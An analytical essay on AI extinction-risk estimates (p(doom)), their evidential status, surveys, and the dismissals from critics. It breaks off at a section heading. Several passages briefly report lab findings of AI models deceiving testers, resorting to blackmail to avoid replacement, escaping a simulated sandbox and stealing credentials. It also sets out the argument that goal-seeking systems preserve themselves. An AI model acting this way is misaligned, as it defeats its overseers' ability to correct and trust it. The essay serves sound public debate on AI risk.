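# Why probabilistic warnings about AI risk are rejected as belief rather than evidence

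## What a probabilistic warning about AI is

A probabilistic warning about AI is a statement that AI has a given chance of causing some harm, usually by a given date. AI researchers have exchanged such warnings for well over a decade, mostly as individual estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly large catastrophe. Many people who hear such an estimate take it for a statement of faith or a made-up number. Whether they are right depends on what kind of statement the estimate is and what supports it.

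On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within hours, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making AI far more capable than the smartest humans act as people intend. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more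 capable AI systems. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and many readers took Hubinger's reply for a gaffe or for marketing.

The figure is Hubinger's own, and Anthropic has not adopted it, as the Indian newspaper Financial Express pointed out. "More than 10%" sets no upper limit, so 11% and 60% both fit. Hubinger did not explain how he reached the number. He gave no model, no chain of steps with a probability for each, and no set of past cases. He also did not say what he assumed about governments or rival companies, or which observations had influenced him. The first post contained only the number and the statement that a plan was missing. The follow-up adds a little detail, tying the danger to superintelligence and mentioning that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

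These omissions matter when we compare different people's estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70%. But *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon in the statement it cites, while Williams was speaking of the next three years and assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. We therefore can't tell from the percentages whether the three men disagree a great deal or hardly at all.

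News coverage dropped even the few conditions that Hubinger stated. Coxon's time frame ends in about 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036, but in the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), researchers give a more than 10% chance that humanity ends "this decade". The word "could" in the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* makes the figure read as the chance that extinction is possible, when Hubinger was giving the chance that it happens.

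### Frequency, credence and p(doom)

Suppose an airline misplaces six of every thousand suitcases. A passenger checking in can then say that her bag has a 0.6% chance of being misplaced. Her number is a frequency calculated from counted cases, and anyone with access to the airline's records can check it. Now suppose that the same passenger, halfway to the airport, is 80% sure that she locked her front door. The door is either locked or not, and the 80% describes how strongly she believes that it is, based on what she remembers rather than on counted cases. Statisticians and philosophers call such a number a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

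A credence is one person's confidence in a claim, but it isn't arbitrary, because it should change with the evidence. Suppose a traveller is 80% confident that she locked her front door. If a neighbour rings to say the door is standing open, 80% is no longer reasonable, and she can't justify keeping it by saying it was only her opinion.

Hubinger's 10% is a credence. It could hardly be a frequency, because there is no record of how many civilisations built superintelligence and survived. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC both that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk and that 10% was not unreasonable. These remarks would not make sense together if he meant a frequency, but they do if he meant a credence. A person who can't calculate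 the risk can still think that no one knows enough to be nearly certain of survival.

People outside the laboratories tend to hear a probabilistic warning as a measured failure rate. Axios observes that a researcher's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas ordinary listeners think of a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and would never accept such odds from any of them. The comparison is fair about the stakes but misleading about where the number comes from, since an aviation regulator's figures rest on millions of flights and tested parts, while Hubinger's rests on his judgement.

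AI researchers informally call a credence of this kind p(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to put numbers on their beliefs. The term remained insiders' shorthand, half a dark joke, until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, well-known scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn in public, and journalists started collecting people's estimates.

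"Doom" has never had a fixed meaning, though. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. In a 2023 breakdown, Christiano gave about 50% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about 20% to extinction. Hubinger's estimate is more precise than most quoted values of p(doom) because it specifies both the event (everyone dies) and the period (ten years).

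### Belief, chance and evidence

People who argue about a warning like Hubinger's are often arguing about different claims. At least three are in play, and each needs its own kind of support:

- Experts hold a certain belief, for instance that AI could kill everyone. Interviews and surveys can show whether this is so, and it can be so even if AI turns out to be harmless.
- An event has a certain probability, for instance that extinction within ten years has a chance above 10%. Where the number is a frequency, counting settles it. Where it is a credence, people have to ask whether it is reasonable given everything known, and informed people can answer differently.
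- An observation supports the claim. The neighbour's phone call is the simple case: an open door is much more to be expected if the traveller forgot to lock it than if she remembered. An observation about AI would have to work the same way, by being more likely in a world where advanced systems escape control than in one where they don't.

Hubinger plainly made the claim about belief, first for a group without a number ("we really do earnestly believe"), and then for himself with one ("I personally think it is >10%"). He also made the claim about probability, but he phrased it as a belief, and this is where much of the trouble starts. His statement about himself can be read as a report on what he thinks, which is true as long as he is sincere, or as an assertion about the world, which is right only if a figure above 10% is reasonable. A listener who answers "well, that's just what you believe"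 has taken it as a report, though Hubinger presumably meant it as an assertion. Nearly every credence is phrased this way, so nearly every p(doom) is open to the same reply.

The original post offers almost no evidence. The lack of a plan for alignment is an important reason to worry, if true, but it describes the state of a research programme and doesn't show how future systems will behave. He could have cited observations from Anthropic's laboratory. Financial Express lists several, including deceptive behaviour in stress tests, blackmail in simulated settings, and a model that broke out of a simulated sandbox and stole credentials. The article then says that "no hard data" backs the warnings. This is true of the 10% figure, since none of the listed experiments yields a percentage and all were controlled tests on systems that Hubinger considers low-risk. But the experiments may still be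 evidence that the danger is real, and the article wrongly treats the lack of data for the figure as a lack of data for the danger itself.

Coxon's statement was entirely a claim about belief, and it covered "the people building AI" in general. Hubinger's reply is one piece of support for it. Later in September, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the Czech site SMARTmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. Palisade concedes that the sample is not representative, because it recruited through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented.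 The interviews therefore show that some insiders hold the belief, but not how common it is.

### The AI Impacts survey

The largest body of data on that point comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

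The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question about catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method of the 2023 round gives the wording, which the team has kept almost unchanged from year to year. The general version asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version narrows the cause to human inability to control advanced AI, and a third limits the period to the next 100 years.

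In the 2024 round, the median answer to the general version was 10%, up from 5% a year before. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Portfolio also reports that, across all three versions combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more.

It is tempting to set this 10% beside Hubinger's and conclude that he speaks for the field. The two numbers answer different questions. Extinction by 2036 is one way, among many, in which "extinction or severe disempowerment at any time" could come about, and an event can never be more probable than a wider event that contains it:

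P(extinction by 2036) ≤ P(extinction or severe disempowerment, ever)

A researcher who answered 10% in the survey could therefore give Hubinger's scenario 1% or less without contradiction. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the reported probability refers to literal extinction, and some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind. On this evidence, Hubinger is probably more worried than the typical published machine-learning researcher was in late 2024.

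The respondents as a group did not follow the rule above. In 2023, one of the narrower versions of the question drew a median answer of 10%, while the general version drew 5%. Different people saw different versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but a gap that large in the wrong direction gives some idea of how imprecise the answers are. In the peer-reviewed paper on that round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked.

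Nine in ten of the researchers invited did not reply, so a sceptic will suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano worked through an example in which worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as the rest. A true share p of worried researchers then appears in the results as 3p/(1 + 2p), so an observed 40% would correspond to a true share of a little under 20%. Under the same assumption, the 51% observed in 2024 would correspond to about 26%. Even after that large correction, about a quarter of the field would give catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance.

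There are reasons to think the real bias is smaller. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found the same median of 5%. These people are unlikely to have joined because they felt strongly about the subject, so the result is fairly good evidence against selection bias. But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same estimate as everyone else, the estimate doesn't depend much on special study of it.

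Another weakness of the survey is that frontier companies now publish less at the six venues. Portfolio reports the authors' view that these companies' staff are probably underrepresented in the sample as a result. Alexander counts this in the survey's favour because most respondents are academics with no company behind them, and it does help him rebut the idea that the worry is a corporate invention. But it is a drawback for Coxon's claim, because "the people building AI" at OpenAI and Anthropic are the group that Grace's data cover least.

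The survey supports a claim about belief. In late 2024 serious concern was common among published AI researchers, too common to attribute to a handful of eccentrics. How likely the catastrophe is remains open, and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, tend to give much lower figures than AI specialists. The questions also did not ask how the catastrophe would come about. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the 2023 round and regretted it, complained to Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, of "baseless speculation" with no mechanism specified. Grace herself, in the AI Impacts guide, calls the answers guesses and probably not reliable forecasts. She thinks they are worth having because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and because policy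 rests on somebody's guess in any case. She advises treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problem rather than acting on the exact numbers.

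## How the warnings are dismissed, and by whom

Most of the prominent people who dismissed Coxon's and Hubinger's posts criticized the people giving the warning instead of arguing for a lower percentage. They said that these people belonged to a cult, were lying, had something to sell, or were like others who had predicted doom before and been wrong. Any of these charges could be true of a given speaker without changing the risk. We therefore have to separate what each charge implies about the speaker from what, if anything, it implies about AI.

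### The warning as religion

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the best-known version of this charge in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, living things fight for survival because they evolved to, and a computer program did not evolve that way, so it will not decide to kill anyone. He also argues that the people who worry about AI offer no testable hypothesis, call for extreme measures, and belong to a movement that resembles millenarian cults awaiting the end of the world.

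Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, developed a method for breaking arguments like this into their premises. They gave a group of language models transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. For every conclusion a guest expressed, the models listed the premises behind it and labelled each one as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a belief about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The models also supplied premises that the conclusion needed but the speaker had left unsaid, and 76% of the 1,943 conclusions had at least one. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

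The half of Andreessen's essay about machines rests on a definition (AI is a tool, not a creature), a present fact (people control it) and a causal belief (only evolution produces a drive to harm rivals). The argument depends mostly on the causal belief, which his opponents deny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard case against that belief, which is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. The system doesn't need to be alive or hate anyone for this to be true. The half about cults rests on an unstated premise that a belief people hold in a cultish way is probably false.

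Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists on existential risk disagree mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about present facts or values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence impossible to control permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with attacks, as they did after earlier breakthroughs, so that a personal AI assistant will screen out manipulative messages the way a spam filter does. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and says that guaranteeing their safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

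This finding counts against the view that pessimists can't give reasons for their beliefs. Across all topics, they offered slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists, 5.85 against 5.47. But a three-hour podcast attracts guests who like to reason aloud, and the method records only what people say. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about whether the premises are true or why anyone holds an opinion. Someone who became afraid first and learned the arguments later would look the same in their data.

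Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence company Palantir, revived the charge on Fox News eight days after Coxon's post. The conservative American site Townhall (2026) quotes him as calling the view "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He argued that the dominant culture in the AI laboratories is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He said effective altruists had prophesied the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing", so the prophecy could not come from knowledge of the technology.

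Sankar's chronology is off. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces effective altruism to 2009, but the idea of a machine that improves itself until it far outstrips its designers goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Sankar is right that the fear is older than today's systems, but that helps the worried side as much as it hurts them. By 2008, theorists were arguing that goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves. A model in one of Anthropic's simulations later resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, and the theory looks better for having predicted such behaviour in advance. However, Mounk mentions in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that some people suspect models pick up such behaviour from the science fiction in their training data, which would make the simulation weaker evidence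 for the theory.

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because of how people came to believe it. A child who learns from a superstitious grandmother never to drink from the old well may still be right about the well. But the origin of a belief does matter when someone's conviction is the only evidence available. If Hubinger would have said 10% whatever he had seen in the laboratory, then his saying it gives a listener no evidence about AI. So the religion charge, if true, would be a reason to disregard the believers' testimony, but it would not show that the risk is small.

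In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the pseudonymous blogger segyges makes a similar argument without the comparison to religion. He or she argues that people believe in inevitable doom because the idea is catchy, and that their opinions have not moved although the technology has changed. The second claim, at least, can be checked. Some opinions did move, since the median answer in the AI Impacts survey doubled in a year and Hinton began to warn in public only in 2023. But they moved towards alarm, which would also happen if a catchy idea were spreading. The argument is also about belief in "inevitable" doom, which is a much stronger belief than Hubinger's.

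Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford lecturer whom Mounk interviewed in September 2026, also points to where the fear comes from. He calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people know from films, and likens it to an alien landing. The comparison is at least a claim about probability, but a weak one, because several companies are openly trying to build AI more capable than people and nobody is trying to bring aliens to Earth.

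### The warning as hoax or ideology

On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the administration repeatedly attacked effective altruism around the same time. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, said that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pressing for regulation.

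Calling the warnings a hoax is hard to reconcile with calling them ideology, because a hoaxer does not believe the story and an ideologue does. The hoax accusation is also less plausible when people risked or gave up money to give the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, as Alexander recounts, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions too. People who accept such losses are unlikely to be pretending, though they can be mistaken.

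The claim that the warnings are ideology has some basis in fact. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and backers. Neither Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. So the movement did help to build the field that now issues the warnings. But nobody in the administration explained why that would make the risk unreal, and the movement is far too small to account for the worry. A Politico poll that Forlini cited found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

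When the administration gives a reason, it is usually that the safety worldview would slow American companies down and let Chinese ones overtake them. That might be a good argument against a slowdown, but it has no bearing on whether Hubinger's estimate is reasonable. Forlini adds that officials fear for the stock market, which AI shares have lifted, and that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit public anxiety before it leads to legislation. The newsletter writer Zvi, who is himself on the worried side, describes the attacks as ad hominem in *AI #189* and sees them as an attempt at "negative polarization", which means getting people to oppose AI safety because of who supports it.

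On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax remark, Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an AI safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In early October Trump also put Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI taskforce, a choice that Zvi called excellent. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the podcaster Shapira discussed the White House summit and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a turn towards safety.

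Trump's acceptance of some precautions does not show that he changed his mind about extinction. An official who considers extinction risk nonsense can still want auditors, for instance because a company's AI agents have broken into someone else's computers. A voluntary text also commits a government to little, and companies can point to it when legislators propose something stricter. But rejecting the belief evidently did not stop Trump from accepting these precautions, so people who want precautions may be able to get a few without first winning the argument about p(doom).

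### The warning as marketing

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. He says the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can comprehend, and that the danger of the product serves as proof of their genius. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He writes that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the numbers. Ball thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe the myth, so he does not accuse the industry of lying.

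Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, a blunter piece, criticizes the two posts by Coxon and Hubinger. It argues that alarmed insiders want the public to accept AI as inevitable and discuss only how to build it, not whether to. Apart from Coxon, nearly all of these insiders still work at the companies they describe as a threat to humanity.

Alexander distinguishes three motives that cynics attribute to AI companies that warn of danger. The companies might be hyping their product, since software powerful enough to kill everyone would also be capable of office work. They might be distracting the public from present harms, or seeking regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander calls all three stories clearly false. His best evidence is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI years before he founded Anthropic in 2021, which makes it hard to see those discussions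 as a sales pitch for the company. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and others who feared that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO.

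Alexander's other main claim is that experts without ties to the big companies are "just as concerned" as those with them, which is more than his evidence shows. The AI Impacts survey covers mostly academics, and he offers no comparable figure for company staff. He also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to speak freely. Still, many researchers with no AI company to promote are worried, which is enough for his purpose. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a financial stake in AI doesn't reliably lead people to issue warnings.

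Ball's argument holds up better against this than the conspiracy theories do, because he grants that the speakers are sincere. But the history he gives weakens his argument. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. It seems closer to the truth that people who already knew the story later founded companies than that the companies imposed the story on everyone else. He has a fair point that reporters should look beyond the people who build the systems, but if they do, they will find many independent researchers who are worried too.

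Swoboda and colleagues examined the related charge that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation, privacy violations and biased algorithms. According to this argument, such talk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future, all of which draws effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about extinction. More investment could also fund work on both present and future harms. One member of the team works at the Future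 of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptic may want to check the reasoning independently.

None of this answers Defector's complaint about the people who stay in their jobs. Researchers who think rivals will build superintelligence anyway can stay and try to make it safer without contradicting themselves. But that defence assumes superintelligence is inevitable, which is the claim Defector accuses insiders of promoting, and a listener is entitled to ask for evidence for it.

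### The warning as one more failed prophecy

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions that nuclear war would kill everyone, that pollution and resource depletion would leave a wasteland, that overpopulation would cause mass starvation, and that global warming would make the planet too hot for human life. It observes that civilisation is still here and adds AI as the latest in the series. The article concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. It tries to explain why such predictions are so popular, and finds few of them before modern industrial times. Others draw a conclusion that the article leaves open, that the warnings about AI will prove wrong because the earlier predictions did.

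Suppose we take the list at face value, as four predictions of which none came true. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. For *s* successes in *n* trials it gives

P(the next one comes true) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no successes in four trials, the rule gives 1/6, or about 17%. The figure falls to 10% after eight failures and to 1% after 98. The 17% isn't a sound estimate, because the rule starts from complete ignorance and treats all the predictions as alike, but four failures are still too few to justify ignoring the fifth warning. A sceptic can lengthen the list by adding every sect that named a date for the end of the world, but the result then depends on whether those sects belong in the same set as machine-learning researchers.

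The list of failed prophecies is also selective. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it, so the record would contain no successes however great the danger was. Warnings about disasters that leave survivors don't have this problem, and their record is mixed. Virologists warned of a pandemic for years before covid-19, and engineers warned about the New Orleans levees before Hurricane Katrina. Lists of failed prophecies leave such cases out. They also include warnings that have not yet been tested, such as the claim that a full nuclear war would end civilisation.

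Other predicted disasters didn't happen because people acted to prevent them. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. Someone who knew only that the disaster never happened would count the warning as a false alarm. Overpopulation is a more doubtful case. New varieties of wheat and rice prevented a great deal of hunger, but the best-known forecasters of famine had said it was too late for any remedy, so this success contradicted their forecast. Anyone who defends AI warnings by citing averted disasters has to show, as one can for ozone, that the danger was real and that a particular action removed it.

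Freitas-Groff (2018) replied in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that many past mistaken predictions can't justify dismissing all such worries. But if part of the public expects a technological apocalypse in every generation, widespread alarm is weak evidence that one is coming. This is a good reason to give little weight to the 63% in the Politico poll. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, because that result doesn't depend on the public mood.

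### Pinker's case against the doom scenarios

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has been sceptical of these scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He accepts that AI has real dangers. Unlike Sankar and Trump, he disputes the warnings' claims about AI, and he insists that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. His latest and longest statement is *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a Quillette essay published on 23 November 2026. It aims to separate AI safety from AI doom and begins with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies with factories, kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker also cites Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will extinguish humanity,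 which range from one in five to one in three, and remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He adds that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was then about six weeks away.

This opening is less damaging than it looks. Alexander's estimates cover every route to extinction, so the total chance could be substantial even if the factories and drones were wildly unlikely. The forecasters' most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, and the killing in the passage Pinker quotes comes three years later.

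Pinker had set out his objections in September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate because such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He thinks the people who tell these stories treat intelligence as a single scale of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that a real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

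Alexander answered the letter within days, long before the November essay appeared. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he says that his argument rests on no theory of intelligence, only on the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also points out that in 2022, when language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily. Alexander also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" no machine can be larger than a human because size is not one thing either.

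Alexander has the better of the exchange on capability, since later models proved Pinker's predictions wrong. But greater capability does not by itself make a machine lethal. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker from 27 November, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. The usual reply, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, is that a system seeks resources because they are useful for its other goals, even if it has no desire for power. Informed people such as LeCun and Yampolskiy remain far apart on what would follow from that.

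Pinker has one more objection, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted with approval. The worried, he wrote, start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do lose probability. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is

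0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the probability that all five hold falls to about 3%. Pinker's objection is therefore strong against anyone who is certain of doom. It works against Hubinger's 10% only if the five assumptions average below about 63% and no other chain of assumptions leads to the same outcome. To make that case, Pinker would have to say which assumptions he doubts and how much.

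The grounds that each of these critics gave are as follows.

| Who | Form of dismissal | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Cult | Code has no evolved drive to kill, and the believers offer no testable hypothesis |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir | Religion | Effective altruists prophesied doom before the technology existed |
| Jerry Kaplan, Stanford lecturer | Fiction | The fear comes from films, and the probability is like that of an alien landing |
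| Donald Trump | Hoax | Robots and AI "will not be taking over" |
| Emil Michael, Defense Department | Ideology | The push for AI safety comes from a dystopian worldview |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser | Organised lobbying | Groups linked to effective altruism want regulation that would handicap the United States |
| Ball and Emily Bender, writer and linguist | Industry framing | The industry sets the terms of debate, and the press takes builders for the natural experts |
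| Defector, online magazine | Marketing | Insiders keep building what they warn about and want the public to think it inevitable |
| Readers who go further than Palladium | Failed prophecy | Earlier predictions that technology would end civilisation did not come true |
| Pinker, psychologist | Bad reasoning | Intelligence is not a single scale of power, and the scenarios chain dubious assumptions |

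## Whether a probability without a track record counts as evidence

A listener can believe that Hubinger is sincere, belongs to no cult and has nothing to sell, and still give his 10% no weight, because nobody has a tested way of producing such a number. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026, when p(doom) was back in the news. They object only to forecasts of extinction by AI, and only when officials base policy on them. In the new preface, they explain that they favour numerical forecasts in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

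### The argument step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can decline the bet, but a government that restricts AI forces people to give something up. If officials want to stop companies from releasing models openly, for example, they have to justify this to the people who would have benefited. An official who relies on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained it.

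A forecaster can explain a probability by counting past cases. Car insurers look at accidents among similar drivers, and forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. Choosing the set always takes some judgement, but for drivers the choice might change the answer by only a fifth or so. For AI, people have proposed the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it, which a forecaster would most need to know. *forecasting ai overview* describes one attempt to build a reference class from historical catastrophes and extinctions, but the result is only a starting point for a judgement.

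A good theory can support a probability without a count of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Scientists combine theory with counting to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

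That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a high estimate from an AI expert and a low one from a superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100. We can use forecasters' records on elections and wars to decide whom to trust on those subjects, but extinction has too little in common with them for those records to carry over. Forecasts of extinction also take too long to check, and if one came true, nobody would be left to score it. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who habitually exaggerate rare dangers.

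Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can derive the 10% estimate of extinction risk, but without a reference class or a theory, a sceptic can't derive 0.01% either. A reader made a similar point in a comment on their essay, which concludes that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. The reader noted that this conclusion is itself a claim about probabilities.

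Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This works well for activities that endanger only the people who choose them. But if a company's product might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can also ask for a justification they could reasonably accept. The premise about government therefore doesn't favour the company unless someone first shows that the danger to others is small.

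### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

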